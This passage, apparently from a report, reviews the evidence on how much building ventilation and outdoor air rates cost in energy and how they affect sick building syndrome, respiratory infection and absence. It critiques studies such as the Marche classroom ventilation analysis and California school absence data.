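The committee also got an estimate of the energy cost from Eto and Meyer of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, who simulated a typical office building in ten American and three Canadian cities. According to Janssen, they concluded that raising the outdoor air rate from 5 to 20 cfm per person would increase operating energy costs by less than 5 percent.

The effect is smaller than one would expect from the 180 W per person that the same change saves or adds on a cold day, because most working hours are milder, people and equipment supply some of the heat, and the minimum makes no difference when an economizer is already bringing in more air.

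The EPA later checked the result by modeling a 12-storey office building and 13 variants in Minneapolis, Washington and Miami. Raising the ventilation rate from 5 to 20 cfm per person increased the cost of heating, cooling and ventilation by 0 to 21 percent, with the largest increases in crowded buildings. These percentages look higher than Eto and Meyer's because they exclude lighting and equipment. The EPA estimates that heating, cooling and ventilation make up about half of a building's energy budget, so a 10 percent increase in their cost adds about 5 percent to the total.

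In most of the modelled buildings with economizers, the higher minimum added nothing to the heating bill, because the economizers were already supplying at least 20 cfm per person for much of the winter. A building whose operators follow PNNL's advice and hold the damper at the minimum below 4 °C would lose some of that benefit.

The additional 15 cfm per person usually cost between 2 and 6 cents per square foot a year, according to the EPA's companion report, though results ranged from a saving of 2 cents to a cost of 19 cents. Assuming 150 square feet per worker, the usual cost was $3 to $9 per worker a year. The shadow price of the ventilation floor, meaning the extra cost of raising it by 1 cfm per person, was thus about 20 to 60 cents per worker a year at the energy prices of the time.

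People had expected the minimum to affect energy use far more. The 1979 status report cites claims that ventilation systems used as much as 50 to 60 percent of all the energy in buildings, which made them "popular targets" for savings. Even if that was true, the figure covered whole ventilation systems and showed little about how much energy depended on the minimum outdoor air rate, which ASHRAE had to set. Mudarri, Hall and colleagues, who worked on the question for the EPA, reported that in the mid-1990s people still widely believed that raising the minimum from 5 to 20 cfm per person would increase energy costs substantially.

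Neither Janssen's history nor ASHRAE's foreword mentions a 1975 estimate of what the minimum rates would save or how they might affect people's health. Without those estimates, ASHRAE could not know that the rates would save little in most offices, or tell whether the saving was worth making. The low cost of outdoor air means that even a modest health benefit would justify a higher rate, though it doesn't by itself prove that 5 cfm was a mistake.

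Fisk, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and colleagues later estimated that raising the minimum in American offices from 8 to 10 L/s per person would bring $13 billion a year in economic benefits, and that raising it to 15 L/s would bring $38 billion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs. The estimates count better work performance, fewer short absences and fewer symptoms of sick building syndrome, all of which are much harder to measure than energy use.

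### Sick building syndrome

Sick building syndrome means headaches, tiredness and irritation of the eyes, nose or throat that people get in a particular building and that usually ease when they leave. Doctors cannot trace the symptoms to a specific disease. Reports became common in the late 1970s and the 1980s, when many new offices had sealed windows and little outdoor air, so the 5 cfm minimum was an obvious possible cause.

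Less outdoor air could plausibly cause symptoms by letting chemicals from carpets, furniture, plastics and cleaning products build up. But the same buildings often contained new synthetic materials and more electronic equipment, and many relied on air conditioning. *The sick building syndrome* also lists microbes that breed in stagnant water in humidifiers, drainpipes and ducts. More outdoor air would dilute what they release without removing the source. Danish and British researchers described similar symptoms in buildings where American standards did not apply.

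Investigators in the 1980s also lacked a comparison group, because they did not know how many people had headaches in ordinary buildings that had not generated complaints. The EPA therefore organized a survey of 100 randomly selected office spaces, with measurements in the mid-1990s. Andrew Persily, a NIST engineer who helped design the survey, discusses it in the 2023 ASHRAE Journal podcast *Ventilation in Theory vs. Ventilation in Practice*. In half the buildings, inspectors found no record of the designers' intended minimum outdoor air rate. Where a record existed, many buildings delivered less air than intended, and many others delivered more, often because of economizers.

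This makes it hard to link the syndrome to the standard. A building designed for 5 cfm might have supplied 15 for most of the year, and one designed for 15 might have supplied almost none because someone had sealed the damper. Low ventilation probably made symptoms worse in some buildings, but the evidence does not support the claim that the 5 cfm minimum caused sick building syndrome. *Reducing burden of disease from residential indoor air exposures in Europe*, a later paper from a European health project, still described the direct evidence on ventilation and health as "quite limited".

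### What today's rates rest on

The 15 cfm minimum did not last either. BuildingGreen reported that a draft revision in the 1990s separated the air needed for people from the air needed for the building and its contents, which lowered the total in many cases. The standard, now called 62.1, still separates the two. An office with 200 square feet per worker needs 5 cfm for the person and 12 cfm for the floor area, a total of 17 cfm. With 100 square feet per worker, the total is 11 cfm, which is below the 1989 minimum. The 5 cfm for the person equals the minimum before 1989, and is the rate that satisfies people who have already adapted to the smell.

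Persily joined the revision committee in 1992 and later chaired it. He recalls that the members used research on body odour going back to the 1930s, along with newer work on odours from building materials and furnishings. Most of the experiments were done in offices or test chambers, and the committee used engineering judgment to extend the results to schools, conference rooms and many other spaces. It also debated how much air would control airborne infection, but "concluded we didn't know enough to set those rates". ASHRAE did not publish a separate standard for infectious aerosols, Standard 241, until 2023.

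Critics say that the result ignores health. Harvard Healthy Buildings' *Recommitting to Ventilation Standards for Healthy Indoor Air Quality* argues that the current rates "are not based on health and have not been for decades", and calls for 30 cfm per person, a target that it says engineers used a century ago. Persily disagrees, saying that health was "front and center" in the committee's discussions. Both can be right, since a committee may care about health and still have to rely on odour because that is what researchers have measured. *On the Development of Health-Based Ventilation Guidelines* similarly concludes that the rates in European and American standards mainly address unpleasant smells and air that people perceive as poor.

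ASHRAE warned in the foreword to its 1989 ventilation standard that the standard "does not, and cannot, ensure the avoidance of all possible adverse health effects". Designers can easily forget this warning once the minimum rate is in a building code. Meghan McNulty, an engineer who spoke with Persily on the podcast, described the minimum as the worst building one may legally build and said such minimums tend to become the target.

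## Ventilation and infection: the classrooms of Marche and other natural experiments

The engineers who revised the American ventilation standard in the 1990s decided they knew too little to set rates for controlling infection. Researchers have since studied more outbreaks and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, many schools. Most found more respiratory infections in poorly ventilated rooms, but their estimates of how many more vary widely. The best-known estimate, from classrooms in the Italian region of Marche, is probably too high.

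### The Wells–Riley equation

Engineers usually estimate airborne infection risk with the Wells–Riley equation, which Riley and colleagues published in 1978 in a study of measles at an American elementary school. If someone shares a room with infectious people, the probability P of catching the infection is

P = 1 − exp(−I × q × p × t / Q)

Berkeley Lab's *Building Ventilation* defines the terms as follows:

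- I is the number of infectious people in the room.
- q is the rate at which each of them gives off "quanta" of virus or bacteria.
- p is the rate at which a susceptible person breathes.
- t is the time they share the air.
- Q is the flow of outdoor air into the whole room.

A quantum is the dose that infects 63 percent of the people who inhale it. For a dose of one quantum, the formula gives an infection probability of 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63.

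Suppose one of 20 students in a classroom is infectious for a five-hour school day, and each classmate breathes half a cubic metre of air an hour. The table gives the risk to each classmate for two invented values of q.

| Outdoor air rate (L/s per student) | Risk at 10 quanta per hour | Risk at 100 quanta per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4% | 29% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 13% | 75% |
| 1 | 29% | 97% |

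When the dose is small, 1 − exp(−x) is close to x, so the risk is roughly I × q × p × t / Q. The risk is then proportional to 1/Q, so halving the outdoor air rate about doubles it, as in the middle column. The invented health cost of 1.2/q in the earlier office example has the same shape. At high doses the risk levels off, because most people in the room already inhale enough virus to infect them.

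CO2 measurements can replace Q in the equation. Exhaled breath contains about 38,000 ppm of CO2, so the share of the room's air that someone has already breathed out is (C_in − C_out) / 38,000 ppm. In the six-person test office, this share is 1.4 percent at 10 L/s per person and 5.5 percent at 2.5 L/s. Rudnick and Milton used it to estimate infection risk without measuring airflow, and some experimental controllers minimize a risk calculated in a similar way.

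The equation assumes the air in the room is evenly mixed, so it covers only long-range transmission. Two people talking face to face inhale each other's breath before it has mixed, and opening a damper hardly changes that. A draught can also carry virus straight from one desk to the next. People catch infections at home, on buses and in restaurants too, where the office damper has no effect. Nobody knows what share of ordinary respiratory infections is long-range. *Viral cultures for assessing airborne infectiousness of SARS-CoV-2*, a 2025 review, notes that most epidemiological studies of long-distance spread provided evidence of low or very low certainty and that most could not rule out other routes.

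Virus particles also settle and lose their infectivity, so outdoor air has less effect on infection risk. If these losses remove as much virus as one air change per hour, they are equivalent to 2.1 L/s of outdoor air per student in a 150-cubic-metre classroom with 20 students. In the test office, which has far more space per person, they are equivalent to 12.6 L/s per person. Halving the outdoor air from 10 to 5 L/s per person would then raise the long-range risk by 70 percent in the classroom but by only 28 percent in the office. The rule that halving the outdoor air doubles the risk is therefore more accurate for crowded rooms.

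### The classrooms of Marche

In March 2021 the government of Marche offered schools €9 million for mechanical ventilation. The money paid for units in 316 classrooms at 56 schools that had applied. The region's other 10,125 classrooms still relied on air leaks and open windows. In *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools*, Buonanno, Ricolfi and colleagues (2022) compared COVID-19 cases in the two groups between September 2021 and January 2022. This was a natural experiment because the researchers did not decide which classrooms got ventilation units.

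The Marche researchers counted only cases that belonged to a cluster. Under Italian rules, a cluster was two simultaneous cases in a class until December and three from January.

| Period | Cases with mechanical ventilation | Cases without | Rate with, per 1,000 students | Rate without | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September to 23 December | 18 | 1,272 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 0.45 |
| 7 to 31 January | 13 | 1,818 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 0.23 |
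| Whole period | 31 | 3,090 | 4.9 | 15.3 | 0.32 |

The raw rate was thus 68 percent lower with mechanical ventilation. The paper's main figure, a reduction of at least 74 percent, comes from a measure that leaves out one presumed first case per classroom and counts at most four others. Three other measures gave reductions of 78, 81 and 91 percent.

Buonanno and colleagues also estimated that each additional L/s of ventilation per student lowered the risk by 12 to 15 percent, which compounds to 72 to 80 percent over ten L/s. But the percentage is not constant in the Wells–Riley equation. Going from 1 to 2 L/s halves the long-range risk, while going from 10 to 11 L/s lowers it by only 9 percent. If the equation is right, an average of 12 to 15 percent understates how much the risk rises when a controller cuts a ventilation rate that is already low.

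### Why 74 percent is probably too high

In March 2022, months before the paper came out, the region announced an 82 percent reduction in infections. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, responded in StatsChat's *Blowing in the wind* (2022) that the effect looked too large, because ventilation at school cannot stop students from infecting each other elsewhere. Even if 90 percent of their infections happened at school, the ventilation would have to prevent 92 percent of those to lower the total by 82.5 percent. If only half happened at school, perfect ventilation could not lower the total by more than half.

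Counting only clusters makes the recorded cases more likely to come from the classroom, because a student who catches the virus from a parent and infects nobody in class does not appear in the data. But classmates can also infect each other at football practice, and unrelated cases can occur in the same class at the same time. If 1 percent of students catch the virus elsewhere in a given week, about 0.1 percent of classes of 20 will have three or more such cases by chance. If 5 percent do, about 7.5 percent of classes will. These coincidences were probably common in January, when the Omicron variant was spreading and the region had more than 10,000 new cases a day.

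Counting clusters can also exaggerate ventilation's effect on transmission. Suppose one infectious student comes to class. A cluster of two requires one more infection, so when the risk of transmission is low, the probability of such a cluster is roughly proportional to that risk. A cluster of three requires two more infections, so its probability is roughly proportional to the square of the risk. If ventilation reduced transmission to 0.45 of its former level, clusters of three would fall to about 0.45², or 0.20, of their former frequency.

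That is close to the 0.23 observed in January, when the threshold was three. Buonanno and colleagues concluded from the lower January ratio that ventilation protects students more when a virus is widespread, but the change in the definition of a cluster could explain the lower ratio just as well. The autumn ratio, which corresponds to a 55 percent reduction, is therefore probably a better guide to how much ventilation reduced transmission.

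Even that figure rests on very few events. The 31 cases in ventilated classrooms formed at most 13 clusters, nine in autumn and four in January. If those clusters were independent, a rough 95 percent range for the overall ratio of 0.32 would be 0.17 to 0.55, and it would be wider if several occurred in the same school. The results also differed between provinces. By the measure behind the 74 percent figure, the reduction was 88 percent in Ancona but 29 percent in Pesaro. When Buonanno and colleagues counted only whether a classroom had a cluster, ventilated classrooms in Pesaro were a third more likely to have had one than the others.

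The schools had also chosen to apply for the money. Their head teachers may have been more careful about masks and sick children, or their families more willing to keep a child at home. The regressions adjusted for educational stage and class size, which would not capture such differences. Comparing the ventilated classrooms with each other avoids part of this problem, since all of their schools had applied. Compared with classrooms without mechanical ventilation, the relative risk was 0.29 where the units supplied up to 10 L/s per student and 0.20 where they supplied more. We would expect this pattern if ventilation itself reduced infection, but the comparison divides the 31 cases into even smaller groups.

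Buonanno and colleagues estimated the airflow from each unit's maximum rather than measuring it. They assumed a class of 20 and a unit running at full speed all day, which gave 1.4 to 14 L/s per student. For the other classrooms they cite typical rates below 1 L/s, although schools were opening windows often during the pandemic. If teachers turned noisy units down, or if open windows supplied more air than usual, the true difference in airflow between the two groups of classrooms was smaller than they assumed. That would make the benefit per L/s larger than 12 to 15 percent, so these errors don't explain why the overall effect looks so big.

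The paper also reports excellent agreement with a model of airborne infection, which predicts a relative risk of 0.24 at 14 L/s. Buonanno and colleagues treat this as support for both the model and the result. But the model covers only the air in the classroom, and real students also meet in corridors, on buses and at each other's homes. The observed effect should therefore have been clearly weaker than the modelled one. Lumley had already made this point about the announced figures. Ventilation probably did reduce infections in Marche, but a reduction of about half is easier to believe than one of 74 percent or more.

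### Tuberculosis in Taipei, schools in Georgia, dormitories in Maryland

The largest effect was found for tuberculosis, which spreads almost entirely through the air. Du and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of ventilation improvement during a tuberculosis outbreak in underventilated university buildings*, studied an outbreak at a university in Taipei with 27 cases and 1,665 contacts. Engineers improved the ventilation until the maximum CO2 level fell from about 3,200 ppm to about 600 ppm. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, airflow rose from 1.7 to about 24 L/s per person. None of the university contacts exposed after that developed tuberculosis during an average follow-up of 5.9 years.

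After adjusting for contact tracing and the treatment of latent infections, Du and colleagues estimated that keeping CO2 below 1,000 ppm lowered the incidence among contacts by 97 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 50 to 99.9 percent). This is plausible, since the Wells–Riley equation predicts a reduction of about 93 percent for such an increase in airflow. But doctors were also finding and treating patients during the same period, which tends to end an outbreak even without better ventilation. With only 27 cases, no statistical adjustment can reliably separate the two effects.

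American health officials surveyed elementary schools in Georgia about COVID-19 in late 2020, before vaccines were available. In *Mask Use and Ventilation Improvements to Reduce COVID-19 Incidence in Elementary Schools*, Gettings, Czarnik and colleagues (2021) found 39 percent fewer cases (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 57 percent) in schools that reported improving ventilation than in schools that reported no improvements. Most of the improvements were simple, such as opening windows or running fans, and the researchers had no airflow measurements.

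The 39 percent is hard to interpret because at 45 of the 169 schools the respondent did not know whether ventilation had improved, and those schools had 37 percent fewer cases than the schools that answered "no". Perhaps most of them had improved it, or perhaps the schools that answered "no" differed in some other way, such as being less careful in general. Only 11.6 percent of the schools contacted entered the analysis, which adjusted for the infection rate in each county but not for a school's other precautions. Lumley's objection applies here too, because Gettings and colleagues counted all reported cases. If half the infections happened at school, ventilation would have had to prevent 78 percent of those to produce a 39 percent reduction overall.

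*Impact of Ventilation on Respiratory Virus Transmission in College Residence Hall Cohorts* (Gold, McPhaul and colleagues, 2025) had better measurements but too few students. It followed 368 students in two neighbouring halls at the University of Maryland, one with at least 5 L/s of air per person and one with less. The researchers monitored ventilation and tested symptomatic students and their recent contacts for a range of viruses. They found 8.5 infections per 100 students in the better-ventilated hall and 18.5 in the other.

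The difference shrank after Gold and colleagues adjusted for the higher share of men in the well-ventilated hall. The adjusted odds of infection were 1.4 times as high in the poorly ventilated hall, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 3.3, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a large one. Only seven of the 60 infections occurred in the well-ventilated hall. Gold and colleagues looked for transmission between roommates and found four possible cases, all in the poorly ventilated hall, but they had almost no roommate pairs to compare in the well-ventilated one. They estimate that a future study would need 255 pairs in each type of building to detect a 50 percent reduction.

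Berkeley Lab lists several similar comparisons, including an outbreak of pneumococcal disease in an overcrowded jail. The next table compares some of these results with the ratio expected if all transmission were long-range and only ventilation removed the pathogen. The figures for the jail and the dormitories are odds ratios, and the airflows for the jail, the dormitories and the Army barracks come from Berkeley Lab's list.

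| Setting | Outdoor air rates compared (L/s per person) | Risk at the lower rate relative to the higher | Ratio expected from 1/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| University in Taipei (tuberculosis) | 1.7 and about 24 | 33 (2 to 540) | 14 |
| Jail (pneumococcal disease) | 2.0 and over 3.4 | 2.0 (1.1 to 3.8) | over 1.7 |
| Marche, autumn 2021 | under 1 and about 8 | 2.2 | over 8 |
| Maryland dormitories | 2.0 and 5.9 | 1.4 (0.65 to 3.3) | 3 |
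| Army barracks | 0.9 and 6.8 | 1.5 | 8 |

The jail and the tuberculosis outbreak roughly match the Wells–Riley equation. For common respiratory viruses, the observed ratios are well below the expected ones. Close contact, infections caught elsewhere, settling and decay could all contribute to the gap, as in the barracks. The airflow figures are also rough. Whatever the explanation, an engineer who used the full Wells–Riley effect to forecast how many employees would get sick would probably overstate the benefit of more outdoor air.

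### Equivalent clean airflow and Standard 241

Outdoor air is only one way of removing virus from a room. Filters trap it, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate it. Engineers add these together as equivalent clean airflow, which is the flow of virus-free air that would lower the concentration of infectious particles by the same amount:

equivalent clean airflow = outdoor air + filter efficiency × recirculated air + clean air from purifiers + the equivalent from ultraviolet lamps

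In the test office, each person might get 28 L/s of supply air, of which 10 L/s is outdoor air and 18 L/s is recirculated. The main filter catches 26 percent of fine particles. If it catches the same share of particles that carry virus, the recirculated air adds the equivalent of 4.7 L/s of clean air, for a total of 14.7 L/s. When an energy-saving controller cuts outdoor air to 2.5 L/s and recirculates the rest, the total drops to 9.1 L/s. The long-range risk then rises by about 60 percent, whereas it would quadruple if only outdoor air counted. The portable purifier adds 30 L/s per person, and when it is running, the risk rises by only 14 percent.

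ASHRAE Standard 241, the 2023 standard for controlling infectious aerosols, requires 15 L/s of equivalent clean airflow per person in offices and 20 L/s in classrooms. The ordinary ventilation standard requires about 5 L/s of outdoor air per person in the test office. Designers can make up the difference with filters and purifiers.

These higher rates apply only when a building is in "infection risk management mode", which its owner or operator might switch on during a severe influenza season or when health authorities advise it. For the rest of the year, the building can return to its ordinary minimum. A controller that optimizes only energy use would not switch this mode on, so the protection depends on a person noticing that an outbreak has begun.

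The rates in Standard 241 also look more exact than the evidence behind them. Berkeley Lab concluded that existing studies contain too little information to support a specific minimum rate for infection control in any type of building, so anyone who sets one must also rely on models and judgment.

### Trials of air purifiers

If equivalent clean airflow is the right measure, portable purifiers should prevent infections much as outdoor air does. Purifiers are also much easier to test in randomized trials than a building's ventilation system, but the results so far are disappointing.

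*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 95 English care homes to receive filters or continue as usual, of which 91 completed the trial. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and communal rooms had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 in the other homes. The adjusted ratio was 0.92 (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33). Neither this difference nor the difference in staff sickness was statistically significant.

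The interval rules out the 50 percent reduction that the trial's public advisers had said would matter, but not a 25 percent reduction, which could still be worthwhile. The filters ran on quiet settings. A communal-room unit delivered 160 cubic metres an hour, or only about 4 L/s per person if ten people shared it. The bedroom units delivered about 17 L/s to a single resident, but there the virus would come mainly from staff and visitors, who usually stand close. Hay and colleagues accept that the airflow may have been too low and that long-range transmission may be a minor route in care homes. They did not monitor air quality, so they cannot tell which explanation is right.

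*Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* describes a trial in American schools that used much more airflow. Each classroom received four purifiers, either working ones or shams with the filters removed. Together, four working purifiers delivered 200 L/s, or 10 L/s per student in a class of 20. Researchers had designed the trial to study asthma, and in 2025 they used its air samples to look for viruses. According to CIDRAP's *HEPA purifiers not tied to less viral exposure in elementary classrooms*, the working purifiers modestly reduced the variety of respiratory viruses in the 200 classrooms but did not reduce viral exposure. The analysis measured virus in the air, not illness, so it does not show whether the purifiers prevented infections. It does weaken the assumption that a purifier's rated airflow is a direct measure of the protection it provides.

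Reviews of the school research are more positive. Erriu, Hasselgard-Rowe and colleagues (2026), in *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, examined 62 publications and concluded that ventilation and filtration both reduce the risk of infection. But only five of the 62 were intervention studies, and more than half used mathematical models for at least part of their results. Many judged success by CO2 or particle levels. Erriu and colleagues say that the patterns they found do not establish causation with certainty, and that models tend to give larger effects because their assumptions are idealized.

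Better evidence may come from Norway. *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control* (Julin, Elgersma and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that included a randomized test of whether purifiers lower particle levels. A larger trial, planned for about 60 schools over two winters, compares purifiers that deliver the equivalent of 3 air changes per hour with near-inactive ones that deliver 0.3.

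### How large the effect probably is

The effect on total infections depends on what share of them comes through the shared air of the room. Call this share s, measured at the original outdoor air rate. If the long-range risk is proportional to 1/Q, then changing the rate from Q_old to Q_new multiplies total infections by

1 + s × (Q_old / Q_new − 1)

When a controller cuts outdoor air from 10 to 2.5 L/s per person, total infections rise by 3s, where s is the share of infections caught from the building's air before the cut. The increase is 15 percent if s is 5 percent and 60 percent if s is 20 percent. The Army barracks data would fit an s of about 7 percent in the better-ventilated buildings, which implies an increase of roughly 20 percent. The share could well be lower in an office, since office workers go home to sleep. Filters, purifiers, settling and decay would reduce the increase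 further.

The evidence supports a substantial benefit from raising ventilation several times over in rooms that get only 1 or 2 L/s of outdoor air per person. A reasonable estimate is that this prevents between a tenth and a half of common respiratory infections among people who spend much of the day there. The lower end is more likely where people have many contacts elsewhere. The benefit for tuberculosis is probably larger.

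There is much less evidence for going beyond 10 L/s. It comes mainly from the best-ventilated classrooms in Marche, the tuberculosis outbreak, and the Wells–Riley equation, which predicts that each additional litre per second reduces infection risk by less than the one before. An engineer can defend 15 L/s as a precaution during an epidemic, but nobody has shown how many more infections it prevents in an ordinary office than 10 L/s does.

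## Ventilation and absence: California classrooms and office sick leave

Hardly any building operators test occupants for viruses, but schools and employers already record sick days, so researchers can cheaply compare absence with ventilation rates over long periods. In California classrooms, illness absence was 1 to 2 percent lower for each extra L/s of outdoor air per person. That reduction could be worth more than the energy needed for the extra ventilation, though it is too small to notice in a single school.

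### Two years of CO2 readings in California

Mendell and colleagues (2013) put CO2 sensors in 162 classrooms at 28 elementary schools in three districts. The sensors sent readings every five minutes for two school years, and the districts supplied daily counts of illness absences for each class. The researchers treated each day's highest 15-minute average as the steady CO2 level and converted it into an outdoor air rate. They compared a class's absences with its average ventilation over the previous 3, 7, 14 or 21 days. The main window was seven days, because it covers the incubation periods of most common respiratory viruses.

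On more than half of the classroom-days, no child was absent because of illness, so the statistical model estimated separately whether a class had any absences and how many it had. The results for the seven-day window follow.

| District | Median outdoor air rate (L/s per person) | Average illness absence | Change in illness absence per extra L/s per person (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
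| South Coast | 7.0 | 2.36% | −1.2% (−2.0 to −0.3) |
| Bay Area | 5.1 | 2.11% | −1.5% (−4.9 to +2) |
| Central Valley | 2.6 | 2.53% | −1.0% (−3.6 to +2) |
| All three | – | 2.36% | −1.6% (−2.9 to −0.4) |

The combined estimate is larger than that for any single district, which suggests that differences between the districts contributed to it. The Central Valley district had the least outdoor air and the most absence, but it also had a harsher climate and different families. An average of the three district results, weighted by their precision, is about 1.2 percent, which is probably the safer figure.

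Season may also account for some of the apparent effect of ventilation. Only the South Coast result was statistically significant on its own, and three quarters of the classrooms there had no ventilation except windows. Teachers open windows in warm weather, when fewer children have influenza. The model used winter to predict whether a class had any absences, but not how many. However, the estimate was similar in the air-conditioned Central Valley, where hot weather is a reason to keep windows shut, though it was very imprecise.

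The estimate grew steadily with the length of the averaging window, from 1.4 percent at 3 days to 1.8 percent at 21 days. This does not fit infection especially well, because if fresh air mainly prevented children from infecting each other that week, the 7-day window should have shown the strongest association. Mendell and colleagues speculate that poor ventilation exposes children to irritants that make them more susceptible over time. Lasting differences between classrooms could also produce this pattern, as could measurement error, since a longer average smooths out bad readings.

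The study lost 25 to 40 percent of classroom-days to communication failures, depending on the district. The outdoor sensors were so erratic that the researchers assumed an outdoor carbon dioxide level of 400 ppm everywhere. Some schools reported no illness for implausibly long periods. After exclusions, the absence data covered 136 classrooms, and the main model used about 30,000 classroom-days.

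The ventilation rates also seem to contain an error. The paper gives each child's CO2 output as 0.0043 L/s, but its ventilation rates match its CO2 levels only if the output is about 0.0052 L/s, which is close to an adult's. In the South Coast, the median CO2 level was 740 ppm above the assumed outdoor level, which gives a ventilation rate of 7.0 L/s per person with the adult's figure and 5.8 with the child's. If the child's figure is right, the classrooms got about a sixth less air than the paper reports, and the combined estimate becomes 1.9 percent per L/s instead of 1.6.

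### School funding against energy

California funds school districts according to attendance, so districts lose money when sick children stay home. Mendell and colleagues estimated the effects of raising average ventilation in the state's classrooms from 4 L/s per person to the state standard of 7.1. Illness absence would fall by 3.4 percent. Districts would receive $33 million more a year, or $5.30 per student, and families would save $80 million in lost wages and time. The extra energy would cost $4 million, or about 64 cents per student.

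These figures are rough. The combined estimate of 1.6 percent per L/s implies a reduction of 4.9 percent, not 3.4. The funding calculation partly offsets this discrepancy by assuming that 2.9 percent of students are ill on an average day, when the schools recorded 2.36 percent.

A bigger problem is that the $33 million is a transfer from the state to the districts, so California as a whole is no richer. The families' $80 million is closer to a real gain, but Mendell and colleagues acknowledge that valuing a parent's time is subjective. Still, this saving would cover the energy cost even if ventilation had only a twentieth of the estimated effect. The margin would be smaller in places with colder winters or more humid summers, or where schools needed bigger equipment.

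A school's energy controller has the 64 cents in its objective and neither of the benefits.

### Sick leave at Polaroid

The office evidence points to a much larger effect but is harder to believe. In *Risk of Sick Leave Associated with Outdoor Air Supply Rate*, Milton, Glencross and Walters (2000) analysed the 1994 sick leave of 3,720 hourly employees in 40 Massachusetts buildings of the camera company Polaroid. They classed each floor's ventilation as moderate (about 12 L/s per person) or high (about 24 L/s per person). Even the moderate rate met the American office standard at the time, 20 cfm (about 9.4 L/s) per person.

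Office workers on the moderately ventilated floors took 1.53 times as much short-term sick leave (95 percent confidence interval, 1.22 to 1.92), after adjustment for age, sex, crowding and other absences. That came to 1.2 to 1.9 extra days a year. The association held when the researchers left out months with long absences, so it was not due to a few very ill people.

The ventilation ratings are a weak point. One hygienist, a Polaroid employee and co-author, assigned them using CO2 readings from most of the floors and his own knowledge of the buildings. He rated the floors without knowing their sick-leave figures, but he knew where employees had complained about the air.

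The focus on office workers also matters. Their short-term sick leave took up 2.00 percent of scheduled hours with moderate ventilation and 1.45 percent with high ventilation. Averages for the whole workforce imply the opposite pattern among manufacturing and technical workers, with roughly 1.3 percent at moderate ventilation and 1.5 percent at high. Milton and colleagues had a sensible reason to concentrate on offices, since factory jobs differ in many ways that affect sick leave. But a benefit of clean air should appear in factories too, and these unadjusted figures show no sign of one.

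The size of the effect is also hard to explain by infection alone. Halving the outdoor air at most doubles the infections that people catch from the room's shared air. For this to raise all short-term sick leave by 53 percent, such infections would have to cause more than half of that leave on the well-ventilated floors. But office workers also catch colds elsewhere and miss work for back pain and migraines. Some other difference between the floors probably accounts for part of the result.

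More outdoor air would pay for itself even if it prevented much less sick leave than Milton and colleagues estimated. Supplying the additional 25 cfm cost about $80 per worker a year, at a price per cfm at least five times the EPA's estimates for typical offices. A day of sick leave cost Polaroid $320, so preventing a quarter of a day per worker each year, about a sixth of the estimated effect, would cover the cost.

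A follow-up, *A study of indoor carbon dioxide levels and sick leave* (2002), tried to test the association experimentally by periodically adjusting the outdoor air supply in a large corporation's offices. It found no difference in sick leave, but according to Mendell and colleagues, it compared only 40 and 45 L/s per person. Almost any theory would predict a negligible effect from that difference, so the result provides little evidence about a controller that cuts the supply from 10 to 5 L/s per person.

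### Weak, seasonal and reversed associations

Estimates from other school studies differ in size, and some differ in direction. The largest comes from *Associations between classroom CO2 concentrations and student attendance in Washington and Idaho* (2004), which covered 434 classrooms. Its results convert to 2.1 to 7.6 percent less absence per L/s, but the study used a single short CO2 measurement in each room and counted all absences, not just those due to illness.

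Deng, Zou and Lau (2021), in *The Adverse Associations of Classrooms' Indoor Air Quality and Thermal Comfort Conditions*, visited 85 classrooms in the American Midwest three times in a year, for two days each time. In the heating season, illness absence was 3 percent higher for each additional 100 ppm of CO2. They found no association outside the heating season. Taken at face value, this suggests that energy-saving controllers could increase absence, because they save the most energy by closing the damper when it is cold. By the CO2 balance, reducing ventilation from 10 to 5 L/s per person adds about 500 ppm, which would mean about 16 percent more absence.

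But the ventilation rate, which Deng and colleagues calculated from the same CO2 readings, had no significant association with absence in either season. They suggest that average and near-peak CO2 levels carry different information. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because they tested eight or more measures of air quality and comfort in two seasons, and we would expect about one significant result even if none of them affected absence.

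In a larger Nebraska study, *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality*, Lau, Bovaird and Nosham (2026) estimated daily ventilation in 304 classrooms, two thirds of which fell short of their design rate. Over the whole year, illness absence was higher on days with more ventilation per person, the opposite of the expected association.

Absence itself could cause this. If 5 of 25 children stay home, the room contains less exhaled CO2, and the calculated ventilation rate per person rises by a quarter even with the damper unchanged. A week-long outbreak would also affect the three-day and five-day averages. Comparing whole schools largely avoids the problem, and in the fall, schools with more ventilation had less illness absence over several of the time windows. Mendell and colleagues ended their windows the day before the absence they were counting. That removes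 the same-day effect but not the effect of a long outbreak, so their estimate could be somewhat too low.

### A district that renovated 45 schools

Most of these studies lack the data to distinguish influenza from a stomach bug. *School district-wide renovations, indoor environmental quality, and illness absence* (Haverinen-Shaughnessy, Clinchard and colleagues, 2026) could distinguish them because it used the reasons for absence that parents gave. It followed 45,428 students over seven school years in a district in the American Mountain West. The district spent $600 million on its schools, renovating 45 of them in phases and replacing much of their ventilation equipment. It also improved its cleaning.

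Students missed 1.34 times as many days through respiratory illness before renovation as after it (95 percent confidence interval, 1.27 to 1.40), a reduction of about a quarter. The paper's headline claim of "over one-third" fits better with an analysis that excludes the two school years most disrupted by COVID-19, where the ratio was 1.80. Each extra L/s of outdoor air per person was associated with 6 percent fewer days of respiratory illness, but with no significant difference in stomach illness, as expected if outdoor air works by diluting airborne viruses.

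That contrast is the best evidence in the study for an infection pathway. Other results weaken it:

- Absence through stomach illness also fell after renovation, by about a fifth. Cleaner desks might explain this, but so might a change in how parents reported illness.
- Adding ventilation, temperature, humidity and cleanliness to the model barely changed the estimated effect of renovation on respiratory absence, so these measurements explain little of it.
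- Total absence was 3 percent lower before renovation than after it.
- In the models of daily absence at whole schools, renovation had no significant association with respiratory absence.

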